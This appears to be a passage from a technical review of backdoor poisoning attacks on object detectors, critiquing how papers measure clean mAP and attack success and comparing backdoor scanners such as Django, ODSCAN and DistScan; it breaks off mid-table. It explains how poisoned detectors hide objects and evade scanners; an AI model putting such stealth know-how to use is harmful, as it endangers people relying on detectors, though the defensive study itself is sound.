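*BadDet+* (2026) compares its own attack with four older ones and variants of two of those. It tests them on COCO and the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, and averages mAP over ten IoU thresholds on both. Its own attack poisons 50 per cent of images, and the others use the default rates from their original papers.

| Test images | Detector | Clean mAP | Lowest backdoored mAP | Highest backdoored mAP |
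|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | FCOS | 39.2 | 35.3 | 38.2 |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | 37.0 | 20.4 | 36.6 |
| COCO | DINO | 50.4 | 38.0 | 46.1 |
| Traffic signs | FCOS | 58.5 | 53.5 | 57.5 |
| Traffic signs | Faster R-CNN | 55.3 | 47.5 | 54.2 |
| Traffic signs | DINO | 59.3 | 41.4 | 58.1 |
| Traffic signs | YOLOv5 | 60.9 | 45.6 | 57.8 |

All 77 backdoored scores, 21 on COCO and 56 on traffic signs, are below the clean score for the same detector. The median loss on COCO is 3.1 points. On traffic signs, detectors trained with randomly placed triggers scored lower than those trained with triggers in fixed positions in 22 of 28 comparisons.

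The score of 20.4 is for Faster R-CNN under the attack by Luo and colleagues, who had measured 36.9 with the same type of detector and the same dataset. The poisoning rate may be one reason for the difference, since Luo and colleagues used 5 per cent but *BadDet+* gives their original rate as 25 per cent. The rate cannot fully explain the difference, because *BadDet+* also tried a variant that deletes the boxes instead of shrinking them to nothing, and Faster R-CNN then scored 36.6.

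The zero-sized boxes may therefore have caused most of the damage. Faster R-CNN learns the width of a box as the logarithm of its ratio to a reference width, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The effect depends on how the training software handles that value. On traffic signs, however, Faster R-CNN scored about the same under both versions of the attack, 49.5 with zero-sized boxes and 50.4 with deleted ones.

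A large drop in clean mAP does not mean that the backdoor works well. Among attacks meant to stop DINO from detecting traffic signs, the one that lowered clean mAP most, to 41.4, succeeded less often than one that left it at 56.3.

### A transformer detector with four kinds of trigger

Liu and colleagues trained 24 backdoored versions of DETR, a transformer-based detector, on COCO. They combined four kinds of trigger with six attack goals and poisoned 30 per cent of the data for misclassification and 70 per cent for disappearance. At an IoU of 0.5, the clean detector had a clean mAP of 72.2, and the backdoored ones ranged from 54.8 to 72.4. Only one scored higher than the clean detector.

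| Trigger | Average loss of mAP over six goals | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in a fixed position | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Mug of varying size, position and viewing angle | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| Picture blended over the whole image | 4.0 | 10.3 |
| Stripes over the whole image | 8.5 | 17.5 |

Liu and colleagues describe their mug attack as harmless to clean performance, but their results support this only for some goals. For example, clean mAP fell by 0.1 points when the attack made objects of a chosen class appear, but by 7.8 points when the false objects could belong to any class. On average, the mug attack lowered clean mAP more than the plain patch did. The COCO-style averages over ten thresholds in their table look less reliable, because in one case the average rises by 3.2 points although the scores at IoU 0.5 and 0.75 both fall.

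Triggers that cover the whole image reduce clean mAP the most, probably because they alter the appearance of every object in a poisoned image. A patch leaves most of the image unchanged, so the detector can still learn from the rest how ordinary objects look.

### The effect of the poisoning rate

For a given attack, a higher poisoning rate usually lowers clean mAP. Luo and colleagues report that raising the rate for Faster R-CNN made the attack more effective but reduced clean mAP. With the penalty in *BadDet+*, clean mAP fell moderately at rates between 30 and 75 per cent, whereas disappearance attacks that only change annotations reduced it severely.

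Across different attacks, the poisoning rate is a poor predictor of how much clean mAP falls. With the fixed patch, DETR lost 0.9 and 1.2 points in the two disappearance attacks, at a rate of 70 per cent, but 1.7 and 3.0 points in the two misclassification attacks, at 30 per cent. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, clean mAP was nearly the same after a disappearance attack on sheep at a rate of 1 per cent (77.1) as after an attack on people at 20 per cent (76.7).

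Stated poisoning rates differ partly because some papers count images and others count objects. In its own attack, *BadDet+* alters one object in half of the images, which is about 7 per cent of COCO's objects. That is close to the 5 per cent in the experiments by Luo and colleagues, although the stated rate is ten times higher. *BadDet+* also caps the rate when it runs out of images with an object large enough to carry the trigger, so its highest stated rates can exceed the actual ones.

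The choice of target class can matter as much as the poisoning rate. Chan and colleagues poisoned 30 per cent of the VOC 2007 images so that a single trigger changed the class of every object. Faster R-CNN's clean mAP was 66.4 when the target class was "person" and 63.0 when it was "sheep". VOC contains many people and few sheep, so the false "sheep" labels probably far outnumbered the real ones.

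### Differences that have nothing to do with poison

Ideally, the clean and backdoored detectors would differ only in the poisoned images, but in practice they often differ in other ways that also change mAP.

The number of training epochs can also affect clean mAP. Ma and colleagues' explanation for their gains implies that training for as long on clean images alone might have raised mAP by as much or more. If so, the backdoor could have lowered mAP while the extra training offset the loss.

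However, extra training does not always help. On traffic signs, a clean FCOS detector that scored 58.5 fell to about 56.4 after a second round of training with poisoned data and the *BadDet+* penalty. The drop could come from the poison, the penalty, or training too long on a dataset of only about 2,500 images. Giving a clean detector the same second round would help separate these causes, but *BadDet+* does not describe such a test.

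The learning rate and the starting checkpoint (the saved weights from which training begins) raise a similar problem on COCO. The clean scores in *BadDet+*, 39.2 for FCOS and 37.0 for Faster R-CNN, match the published scores for the pretrained models in the PyTorch software library, so its clean detectors are probably those downloads. The backdoored detectors had further or separate training, with a reduced learning rate for the *BadDet+* attack.

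Something in the retraining on COCO may have lowered DINO's mAP by a few points regardless of poison, which would explain part of its large losses there. All seven backdoored versions lost at least 4.3 points, whatever the attack. On traffic signs, where *BadDet+* had to train the clean DINO itself, one backdoored version lost only 1.2. A run on clean COCO images with the same settings would show how much of the loss comes from retraining alone.

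The same detector design can have different clean scores in different laboratories. Luo and colleagues' clean Faster R-CNN scored 37.4 on COCO, and the one in *BadDet+* scored 37.0. This 0.4-point difference is nearly as large as the 0.5-point loss that Luo and colleagues measured for their backdoor.

### How much is chance?

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the images and the initial values of any new weights. A number called the seed determines these choices, so two runs that differ only in their seeds produce slightly different detectors. None of these papers reports how much clean mAP varies between seeds, but some of their side experiments give a rough idea.

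Luo and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN with four different trigger patterns and measured a clean mAP of 36.9 with three of them and 36.8 with the other. Chan and colleagues moved their triggers to random positions in three attacks, which changed clean mAP by 0.1 to 0.3 points. Chance therefore seems to have little effect on clean mAP in these set-ups, so even a loss of 0.5 points on COCO may be real.

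The traffic-sign results vary more. *BadDet+* trained FCOS with triggers of five colourings. Clean mAP ranged from 54.8 to 57.8 in the disappearance attack and from 53.0 to 55.9 in the misclassification attack. The colours ranked differently in the two attacks. The blue trigger, for example, had the lowest clean mAP in the first and the highest in the second. This suggests that most of the spread is chance, as expected with so few training images.

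The standard deviation of these scores is about 1.2 points. If all of it is chance, the difference between the averages of k clean and k backdoored runs has a standard deviation of

1.2 × √(2/k)

With one run of each, the standard deviation of the difference is 1.7 points, so a two-point loss could easily be due to chance. With five runs of each, it is 0.76 points, and a two-point loss would be 2.6 standard deviations from zero.

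All 56 traffic-sign scores are below the clean ones, but they are compared with only four clean detectors, one for each design. If the clean FCOS happened to score 1.5 points above its usual level, the losses in all 14 FCOS comparisons would be 1.5 points too large. Chance could explain some of the smaller losses this way, though not plausibly losses of 10 or 15 points.

### A buyer without a clean twin

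Researchers can measure a drop in clean mAP because they can compare the poisoned detector with one trained in the same way without the poison. Someone who downloads or buys a detector normally sees only one score. If that score is 56, they cannot tell whether the detector would have reached 58 without poisoning.

Comparing mAP across different detectors is a poor way to spot a backdoor, because a backdoored detector can score higher than a clean one of another design. On COCO, all seven backdoored versions of DINO in *BadDet+*, including one that had lost 12 points, scored higher than the clean Faster R-CNN. On traffic signs, several backdoored FCOS detectors scored above 56, while a clean Faster R-CNN scored 55.3.

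A worked example shows how little a low score reveals. Suppose honest detectors for a certain task have an average mAP of 55 with a standard deviation of 2 points, because their makers used different data, settings and checkpoints. Suppose also that backdoored ones have an average of 53 with the same spread. For bell-shaped distributions, a score of 53 is then

e^(2² / (2 × 2²)) = e^0.5 ≈ 1.65

times as likely from a backdoored detector as from an honest one. If 1 per cent of detectors on offer have a backdoor, a score of 53 raises the probability to only 1.6 per cent.

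If we could compare the detector with one trained the same way on clean data, the same two-point loss could be strong evidence that something had gone wrong in training. If the scores of identically trained detectors had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between two of them would have a standard deviation of 0.42 points, and a two-point loss would be almost five standard deviations. Even then, the cause could be careless annotation or a badly chosen learning rate rather than a backdoor.

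Few buyers can train a clean twin for comparison. A company that outsources its training has the data but usually lacks the computing power or expertise, and a user who downloads a poisoned dataset has no clean copy of it. For a standard design trained on a public dataset, the developers' published score can serve as a reference. A DINO that scored 38.0 mAP instead of 50.4 would look suspicious. No such reference exists for a detector fine-tuned on private images.

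### Attacks that fail the clean test

Researchers count a backdoor as successful only if clean performance stays good. Chan and colleagues, for example, list a clean mAP similar to an unpoisoned detector's among the signs of a successful attack. Researchers therefore have a reason to adjust or abandon attacks that lower clean mAP. For instance, *BadDet+* sets the weight of its penalty to 1 for three detectors but to 0.001 for YOLOv5, to balance clean mAP against attack strength.

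Such choices can make published losses in clean mAP look smaller than those from poisoning in general. Suppose the losses from all attempted attacks are spread evenly between 0 and 6 points, and researchers publish only the attacks with a loss below 2 points. The average loss would be 3 points over all attempts but 1 point in the published papers.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, trained detectors to test a method of finding backdoors. They kept a backdoored detector only if its mAP at IoU 0.5 was above 60 on clean images and below 5 on triggered ones. The final collection has 216 backdoored detectors and 72 clean ones. It cannot show how often poisoning ruins clean performance, because they excluded backdoored detectors that performed poorly on clean images.

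Their limit is a fixed score rather than a comparison with the same model trained on clean data, so how strict it is depends on the dataset. A YOLOv3 that scored as high as the one Ma and colleagues trained on VOC could lose 26 points and still pass. On COCO, Luo and colleagues' clean Faster R-CNN scored 58.1 at that threshold, so it would have failed.

Comparisons with older attacks are less exposed to this kind of selection. *BadDet+* reports the score of 20.4 even though no buyer would accept such a detector. But researchers who present a new attack have little reason to find the best settings for its competitors, so the older attacks may have lowered clean mAP more in *BadDet+* and in the study by Liu and colleagues than they would if a careful attacker tuned them.

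The selected results may be more relevant to a buyer, because an attacker who trains the detector can also discard the failures. Suppose a backdoor lowers clean mAP by one point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points between attempts due to chance. The best of ten attempts would lose only about 0.2 points on average.

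## Measuring a detector on images that carry the trigger

An evaluator who knows the trigger can add it to the test images and test how the detector responds. Researchers do this with their own attacks, and an owner who has found a suspicious patch in the training data could do the same. The result depends heavily on the metric. On triggered images, mAP can stay almost constant when the detector stops detecting most people, and it can fall nearly to zero when the detector still finds more than half of the objects.

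### Two lists of annotations

Chan and colleagues add the trigger to every test image and score the detector twice, once against the true annotations and once against the targeted labels.

A working attack lowers the detector's score against the true annotations. The table gives results for Faster R-CNN on COCO, with "person" as the target class. The added-box attack was not scored against the true annotations.

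| Attack | mAP, clean images | mAP, triggered, true annotations | mAP, triggered, targeted labels | AP for "person", clean images | AP for "person", triggered, true annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added box | 38.6 | – | 38.5 | 58.4 | – |
| Changed class, triggered objects | 36.1 | 5.3 | 56.7 | 58.0 | 23.1 |
| Changed class, every object | 35.3 | 16.9 | 37.5 | 57.6 | 32.5 |
| Deleted box | 36.9 | 36.1 | 36.5 | 56.8 | 11.2 |

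For the disappearance attack, mAP against the targeted labels cannot show whether the backdoor works. Those labels contain no people, so mAP covers only the other 79 classes. Over those classes, the clean score is 36.6 and the score on triggered images is 36.5. A detector with no backdoor would score about the same on the triggered images, because its boxes around people would not count.

When the attack changes classes, every object in the targeted list is labelled "person", so mAP equals the AP of that one class. A clean detector would still score roughly 0.3 × 58 = 17, because it would find the real people, who make up about 30 per cent of COCO's test objects. The score of 56.7 is evidence of a backdoor because it is far above 17, but it does not show that the detector has stopped reporting the true classes. If the detector reports both "car" and "person" for a triggered car, the "car"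 box does not lower the score, since the targeted list has no cars.

For the added-box attack, AP for "person", measured against the targeted labels, rose from 58.4 to 70.8 because the detector found the triggers more reliably than it found real people. The mean AP over all classes hardly changed.

### One class in eighty

If the trigger affects a single class, the change in mAP is the change in that class's AP divided by the number of classes. In the disappearance attack on COCO, AP for "person" fell by 45.6 points, so mAP should have fallen by 45.6 / 80 = 0.57. It fell by 0.8. The same calculation works for Chan and colleagues' other disappearance results:

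| Test images | Detector | AP for "person", clean | AP for "person", triggered | Predicted fall in mAP | Observed fall in mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 80 classes | Faster R-CNN | 56.8 | 11.2 | 0.57 | 0.8 |
| COCO, 80 classes | YOLOv3 | 75.3 | 32.1 | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| VOC, 20 classes | Faster R-CNN | 76.6 | 27.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| VOC, 20 classes | YOLOv3 | 76.8 | 51.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The remaining differences come from rounding and from small changes in the other classes. Even if the COCO detector had missed every person, the person class would have lowered mAP by only 56.8 / 80 = 0.71 points. That class contains about 30 per cent of the objects but has only 1.25 per cent of the weight in the mean. An evaluator who saw mAP fall from 36.9 to 36.1 could easily conclude that the trigger has no effect, although the attack success rate was 80 per cent.

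Attacks that affect every class do lower mAP. When each trigger changed the class of one object, mAP on COCO fell from 36.1 to 5.3, and the average AP of the 79 classes other than "person" fell from 35.8 to 5.1. AP for "person" also fell, from 58.0 to 23.1, although the attack does not change the class of real people, because cars and dogs misclassified as people count as false positives.

The patch itself can cause some of the fall, because it covers part of the object. Luo and colleagues checked this by running clean detectors on the same triggered images. Their white patch covered 1 per cent of each object's box.

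| Detector | Fall in mAP, clean detector | Fall in mAP, backdoored detector | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 2.2 | 26.3 | 24.1 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 4.3 | 31.3 | 27.0 |
| TOOD | 2.5 | 27.6 | 25.1 |

The last column is the best estimate of the backdoor's effect. Without the clean detectors to compare against, a four-point loss from a harmless patch could look like a weak backdoor.

### Low mAP while objects remain visible

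Luo and colleagues judged their disappearance attack by mAP alone. *BadDet+* repeats it on COCO and also counts how many triggered objects disappear:

| Detector | mAP on triggered images | Objects that disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 3.75 | 44% |
| FCOS | 4.89 | 29% |
| DINO | 0.19 | 98% |

The first two detectors have almost no mAP left but still find most of the triggered objects. *BadDet+* attributes this to duplicate detections and to phantom boxes near the objects.

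A small calculation shows how extra boxes can have this effect. Suppose there are 100 objects of a class and the detector still places a correct box on 56 of them, but ten false boxes rank ahead of each correct one. Precision is then 1/11 at every correct detection, and

AP = 0.56 × 1/11 = 0.05

If the detector produced no false boxes, AP would be 0.56. An owner would want to know about both problems, but missing a pedestrian is more dangerous than detecting the same pedestrian eleven times, because the car will not brake in the first case and probably will in the second.

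The two measurements differ in other ways, which may explain part of the gap. The mAP test puts a trigger on every object at once, whereas the count puts a trigger on one object at a time, using a separate copy of the image for each. The mAP also averages over IoU thresholds stricter than the 0.5 used for the count.

AP can also make an attack look weaker than it is, because it has no confidence cut-off. Chan and colleagues, using a cut-off of 0.5, counted 55 per cent of people as having disappeared with YOLOv3 on VOC. Yet AP was 51.0, which is possible only if at least half of the people still had a correct box at some level of confidence. Some of the people counted as having disappeared must therefore have had correct boxes with confidence below 0.5. The average confidence of vanished boxes was below 0.22, too low for most systems to act on, but such boxes can still raise AP if few false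 ones rank above them.

### What an attack success rate counts

Attack success rate avoids these problems by counting the attack's successes directly, but papers divide that count by different totals. Suppose a test set has 100 triggered objects. The detector finds 80 of them without the trigger, but only 8 of those 80 with it. The attack has hidden 72 objects, so its success rate is 90% if a paper divides by 80 and 72% if it divides by 100.

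| Rule | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that vanish, out of all objects | 72 / 100 | 72% |
| Objects that vanish, out of those found without the trigger | 72 / 80 | 90% |
| Objects not found, out of all objects | 92 / 100 | 92% |

Chan and colleagues use the 72 per cent rule, and *BadDet+* uses the 92 per cent rule. Cheng and colleagues used the 90 per cent rule to calculate their figure of 93.5 per cent for YOLOv3. By the rule in *BadDet+*, a clean detector that ignored the trigger would have a "success rate" of 20 per cent, because it misses 20 objects anyway. *Mask-based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) excludes such misses by comparing each image with and without the trigger.

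Counting images instead of objects can inflate the rate much more. In the formula that Liu and colleagues give for misclassification, an image counts as a success if at least one of its objects gets the false class, although they elsewhere describe the rate as a share of objects. If an image has seven objects and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of changing class, the chance that at least one does is

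1 − 0.7⁷ = 0.92

A rate of 92 per cent per image can thus correspond to 30 per cent per object.

### Objects with two labels

The usual success rate for a misclassification attack counts an object as a success if the detector places a box of the false class on it, even if the detector also keeps a box of the true class. This can happen because detection software normally removes overlapping boxes only within a class, so it can keep both a "person" box and a "car" box in the same place.

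*BadDet+* therefore adds the true detection rate, the share of triggered objects that the detector still finds under their true class. On COCO, it gives these results for the *BadDet* attack that changes the class of a triggered object:

| Detector | Objects that gain the false class | Objects that keep the true class | Objects whose class is really replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 99.5% | 75.9% | about 24% |
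| Faster R-CNN | 99.5% | 44.7% | about 55% |
| DINO | 99.3% | 58.3% | about 41% |

The last column follows from the other two. With FCOS, almost every object gains the false class, so nearly all of the 75.9 per cent that keep the true class have both, and only about 24 per cent have the false class alone. The success rates are similar for all three detectors, so they don't show that the false class replaces the true one much more often on some detectors than on others. With the penalty that *BadDet+* adds to the training loss, the true detection rate was at most 3.2 per cent on all three detectors.

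The original *BadDet* results show signs of double labels. In one test on VOC, *BadDet* used a single trigger meant to make the detector label every object in the image a sheep, and reported that this worked for 69 per cent of the objects. But the average AP of the other 19 classes, measured against the true annotations, fell only from 62.6 to 55.0. AP could hardly have stayed that high if the detector had stopped reporting the true class for 69 per cent of the objects, so it probably still reported the true class for most of the objects it labelled as sheep.

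A low true detection rate does not by itself show that an object changed class, because the object may have vanished instead, so a report needs both rates. Even together, they do not show which label has the higher confidence, and a system that acts only on the most confident box at each location may ignore the other. The IoU threshold matters less. In *BadDet+*'s own attack, both rates were stable up to a threshold of 0.8.

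### Other sizes and positions

A sticker that is 50 pixels wide in an image taken from two metres away is 10 pixels wide from ten metres. Liu and colleagues trained DETR with a 50-pixel patch in the top-left corner and then resized the patch for testing. The attack success rate was 87 per cent at 50 pixels, about 70 per cent at 100 pixels and below 10 per cent at 10 pixels.

*BadDet+* finds a similar weakness in the attack by Cheng and colleagues, which scatters patches of one size over the background. With Faster R-CNN, 62 per cent of objects disappeared when the test patch was the same size as in training, but 38 per cent disappeared when its size depended on the object. After training with patches of random sizes, 62 per cent disappeared in both tests.

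The trigger's position can matter even more. Liu and colleagues trained detectors with a patch in one corner of the image, then moved the patch across the whole image in steps of 50 pixels and averaged the success rate over all 144 positions. An attack meant to change the class of every object succeeded 85 per cent of the time in the trained corner, but 4.5 per cent on average. For an attack that made objects of random classes appear, the average was 58 per cent. When detectors were trained with a mug as the trigger, in varying positions and sizes, moving it lowered the success rate little, and the class-changing attack averaged 83 per cent.

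A defender who tested the corner-trained detector only with a patch in the middle of the image might wrongly conclude that it had no backdoor.

Chan and colleagues report that random trigger positions made little difference, but they randomised the positions in the training images too. Their result therefore shows that a detector can learn a trigger whose position varies, but not that a trigger learned in one position works in another.

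### Triggers in front of a camera

Printing, lighting, viewing angle and blur change how a physical trigger looks. *BadDet+* trained detectors on images of traffic signs with a blue square pasted in by software, then tested them on photographs of signs that carried a real blue square. The table gives the share of signs that disappeared from the detectors' output, for the attack with the added penalty and for one that only deletes boxes.

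| Detector | Penalty, pasted trigger | Penalty, real trigger | Deleted boxes, pasted trigger | Deleted boxes, real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.8% | 59.6% | 59.0% | 14.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.9% | 62.0% | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| DINO | 97.8% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 70.3% |
| YOLOv5 | 93.0% | 65.6% | 65.1% | 35.5% |

Every rate is lower with the real trigger, and double labels are more common. For FCOS with the penalty, the true detection rate in the misclassification attack was 7 per cent with pasted triggers and 44 per cent with real ones. In an extreme case, the *BadDet* attack on Faster R-CNN, trained with triggers in random positions, added the false class to 98 per cent of the photographed signs but removed the true class from fewer than 0.5 per cent.

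Other physical tests found much higher success rates. Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, filmed the blue T-shirt with the bear in 19 videos with about 11,800 frames. They counted the frames in which the detector failed to draw a box around the wearer. In open outdoor scenes, at distances up to seven metres, three one-stage detectors missed the wearer in 98 to 99 per cent of frames on average. The lowest rate in any video with the bear in view was 83 per cent, for YOLOv3 indoors while the wearer turned in a full circle.

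The difference is probably because these detectors were trained on photographs of the actual shirt, so there was no gap between a pasted trigger and a real one. *Physical Backdoor* (Yin and colleagues, 2024) also found no loss for detectors that use thermal cameras. The highest success rate was 98.2 per cent in digital tests and 98.4 per cent at a real traffic intersection and car park, though these best results don't show how the attack typically performs.

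Counting video frames also overstates the evidence. At 60 frames per second, an eight-second video has 480 frames of the same people in the same light, so the 19 videos are closer to 19 tests than to 11,800. The success rate also depends on which frames are counted. Ma and colleagues report a success rate of 100 per cent for CenterNet in the video with the full turn, but also write that detectors find the wearer when the bear is hidden. Both can be true only if frames without a visible bear are excluded.

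Results by distance and angle are more useful than one average. Zhang and colleagues took 100 frames in each of several zones, covering distances of 1 to 5 metres and angles of 15 to 165 degrees, and found that triggers with a fixed pattern became much less effective as distance and angle changed. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) reports that a T-shirt with a printed face worked better as a trigger at shorter distances. Luo and colleagues stuck printed patches on objects such as scissors and a mobile phone, but they show only example frames, which prove that the attack can work but don't measure how often it does.

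A physical test also needs objects that resemble the trigger. Zhao and colleagues define the false trigger rate as the share of frames without the trigger that still set off the backdoor. In the T-shirt videos, the look-alikes were red shirts with the same bear. The detectors still found the people wearing them, although the training photographs had included no red shirts.

### What to report

No single number covers all of these cases. A useful report on a detector with a known trigger would contain the following:

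| Measurement | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|
| AP of every class on triggered images, against the true annotations | A large effect on one class that disappears in the mean |
| The same scores for a clean detector | A loss caused by the patch covering the object |
| Attack success rate per object, with its denominator and confidence cut-off | A low AP caused only by extra or misplaced boxes |
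| True detection rate | A false label that merely joins the true one |
| Number of false boxes per triggered image | A flood of boxes that the per-object rates leave out |
| Success rate at several trigger sizes and positions | A backdoor that works only where the evaluator did not look |
| Success rate with a real trigger, by distance, angle and lighting | A result that holds only for pasted triggers |
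| False trigger rate on similar objects | A detector that responds to far more than the trigger |

The fewer triggered objects a test includes, the less a result of zero disappearances rules out. If none of 300 independent triggered objects disappears, the true disappearance rate is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but only for the trigger size and position tested. Testing every combination of five sizes and nine positions with the same precision takes 45 × 300 = 13,500 triggered images. Software can paste that many triggers in minutes, but filming a physical test on this scale would take weeks.

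## Searching for a backdoor when the trigger is unknown

Someone who downloads a detector usually doesn't know which trigger to test. Trying every possible patch is infeasible, because a colour patch of 10 by 10 pixels has 300 values with 256 levels each and can therefore take more than 10⁷⁰⁰ forms. The real trigger may also have another size or be an object such as a T-shirt. Defenders need clues to guide the search, and they can look for them in the detector's weights, its raw predictions, its input images or its training data.

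### Reconstructing a trigger

Trigger reconstruction, often called trigger inversion, keeps the detector's weights fixed and uses the gradient to change the pixels of a patch until the patch causes a chosen mistake. Training uses the same mathematics, but changes the weights and keeps the images fixed. To reconstruct a trigger, the defender needs the weights and a few clean images of each class.

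For a classifier, the scanner picks a true class and a false class, pastes the patch onto images of the true class and minimises

loss = class error, measured against the false class + β × area of the patch

The number β sets how strongly the search favours small patches. If a very small patch makes the model predict the false class for nearly every image, the model probably has a backdoor. Clean mAP cannot reveal this because it uses only test set images, whereas the scanner creates new images that may contain something close to the trigger.

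Detectors make the search much harder. *ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the one-stage detector SSD produces 8,732 candidate boxes for a 300 by 300 pixel image. Its software then removes low-confidence boxes and near-duplicates, which leaves about eight per COCO image. Because this filter either keeps a box or discards it, it provides no gradient to follow, so the scanner has to work with the raw candidates.

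The scanner is also not given the class the attack affects, the false class, the trigger's location or the location of any false box. An image of that size has about two billion possible boxes. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community, held competitions in finding backdoored models. Several scanners built for classifiers took an average of 50 hours per detector there, when the time limit was ten minutes.

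Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Django*, found another obstacle. In one backdoored detector, 84 candidate boxes surrounded an object, but the true trigger affected only about ten of them. Suppose it raises the probability of the false class to 0.9 in those ten and leaves it at 10⁻¹⁰ in the other 74. The average cross-entropy is then

(10 × 0.11 + 74 × 23.0) / 84 = 20.3

Without the trigger, the loss is 23.0. The attack succeeds because it needs only one confident false box, but adding the trigger barely changes the loss. In disappearance attacks, the loss can be low even when the patch doesn't hide anything. About 85 per cent of the boxes near one object already counted as background before the trigger was added, so the average error was small from the start. In another model, the loss fell below 0.1 although the reconstructed patch hid nothing.

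Django, Shen and colleagues' scanner, therefore weights each box separately. It gives the most weight to boxes that have begun to shift towards the false class but have not yet flipped. Django also shortens the list of class pairs by checking which false classes already appear among the top predictions on clean images. On COCO, this cuts the list from 6,320 pairs to about 93.

ODSCAN, which comes largely from the same research group, works in four steps:

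1. It pastes random patches on or near objects and keeps the five pairs of true and false classes with the highest false-class scores.
2. For each pair, it adjusts a patch for 20 rounds to push all the relevant boxes towards the false class.
3. For another ten rounds, it weights each box by its current probability of the false class, so the boxes that responded dominate the search.
4. It flags the detector if a patch works on at least 60 per cent of the images with a confidence of at least 0.8.

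ODSCAN limits the patch to polygons, because attackers can train a detector to respond only to an exact shape. Like *BadDet+*, both scanners treat disappearance as a change of class to "background" and a phantom object as the reverse. This solves the problem of vanished objects for anyone who can access the raw candidates, because the boxes around the pedestrian remain there even when the final output is empty.

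The confidence test in step 4 is necessary because clean detectors also have weaknesses. A patch designed against a clean detector can succeed on more than half of the images, though usually with lower confidence. TrojAI's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes related weaknesses as "natural" trojans, which arise when a model learns a shortcut such as linking cows with grass. If a scanner finds a natural trojan, no attacker planted it, but something in the scene can still fool the model.

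### How often reconstruction finds the backdoor

Shen and colleagues tested Django on 168 TrojAI models, about half of them clean and the rest backdoored with misclassification or disappearance attacks. The models were SSD, Faster R-CNN and DETR detectors trained on COCO, synthetic traffic-sign scenes or aerial photographs. Django found between 75 and 100 per cent of the backdoored models, depending on the detector and dataset. For SSD on COCO, its reported rates correspond to finding 32 of 36 backdoored models and raising one false alarm.

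ODSCAN also covers attacks that add or move boxes. Its published rates on the TrojAI models correspond to these counts:

| Detector | Backdoored models found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SSD | 54 of 59 | 5 of 60 |
| Faster R-CNN | 54 of 55 | 3 of 60 |
| DETR | 15 of 15 | 0 of 16 |

Overall, it found 95 per cent of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the clean ones. If 1 per cent of the detectors on offer have a backdoor, a positive result at these rates raises the probability that a given detector has one to about 14 per cent. That is too low to conclude that the detector has a backdoor, but high enough to justify a closer inspection, in which the owner can examine the reconstructed patch.

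The competition also scored ODSCAN on a separate test server, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the harder of the two rounds on object detection, ODSCAN reached 0.926 and the next best entry 0.763. Cheng, Shen and colleagues put the best result from analysing weights alone at 0.694. Reese and colleagues similarly judge that, across the whole programme, statistics on the weights were quick to compute but lost much of their power on large models, and that reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach.

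A later test of ODSCAN gave a very different result. Wang, Zhao and colleagues ran it on their collection of 216 backdoored and 72 clean detectors, described earlier, and it classified every one as clean. The attacks they used affect the whole scene at once. One changes the class of every object, and the other two, from *Detector Collapse*, make all objects vanish or flood the image with false boxes.

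The two studies disagree about the attack that changes every class. In tests by Cheng, Shen and colleagues, ODSCAN flagged 29 of 30 detectors with this backdoor and none of 30 clean ones. They reason that the attack is ordinary misclassification applied to more objects. Wang, Zhao and colleagues reply that the attack has no single victim class, so a search for one pair of classes fails.

The gap may be due more to the triggers than to the attack. Wang, Zhao and colleagues varied the triggers' pattern, size and position, and they report that ODSCAN cannot recover structured patterns such as a chessboard. Cheng, Shen and colleagues had reconstructed complicated patterns well, including a traffic sign, but in that test they gave the scanner the false class used in the attack. Careful tuning might also have improved ODSCAN's results, as with older attacks re-run for comparison. A negative result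 from ODSCAN is therefore reassuring only about triggers similar to those it can search for.

### Comparing raw predictions with the training data

Wang, Zhao and colleagues propose DistScan, a method that examines how often a detector proposes each class instead of looking for the trigger. A detector trained on many people and few sheep tends to propose "person" often and "sheep" seldom, even among the weak candidates that its software later discards. Poisoning changes these proportions, and the change is present even on clean images.

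The defender runs the detector on a small set of clean images and collects its predictions before the removal of duplicates. After discarding those with a confidence below 0.0005, DistScan counts how many belong to each class and turns the counts into shares. It then compares these shares, P, with each class's share of the objects in the training set, R, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, R) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ R log(R/M), where M = (P + R)/2

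The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical. Suppose a training set has 60 per cent people, 30 per cent cars and 10 per cent signs. If one detector's raw predictions are 58, 31 and 11 per cent, the divergence is 0.0002. If a second detector's are 75, 18 and 7 per cent, it is 0.013.

DistScan shows that a backdoored detector can differ measurably from a clean one even on clean images like those in a benchmark. Clean mAP misses the difference because most of it lies in candidate boxes that the detector discards before its final output, which may number in the thousands, and in predictions that rank too low to affect AP much.

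The direction of the shift can also help. Attacks that change objects into a target class, or add objects of that class, raise its share of the raw predictions, whereas *BadDet*'s disappearance attack lowers the share of the class it hides. An owner could then focus the trigger search on the class whose share changed.

The main test covered YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, each trained on COCO and VOC. The table also includes MIA, a method for two-stage detectors from *Towards Robust Object Detection* (Zhang, 2024).

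| Attack | DistScan | MIA, Faster R-CNN only | ODSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| False boxes everywhere | 68 of 72 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 72 |
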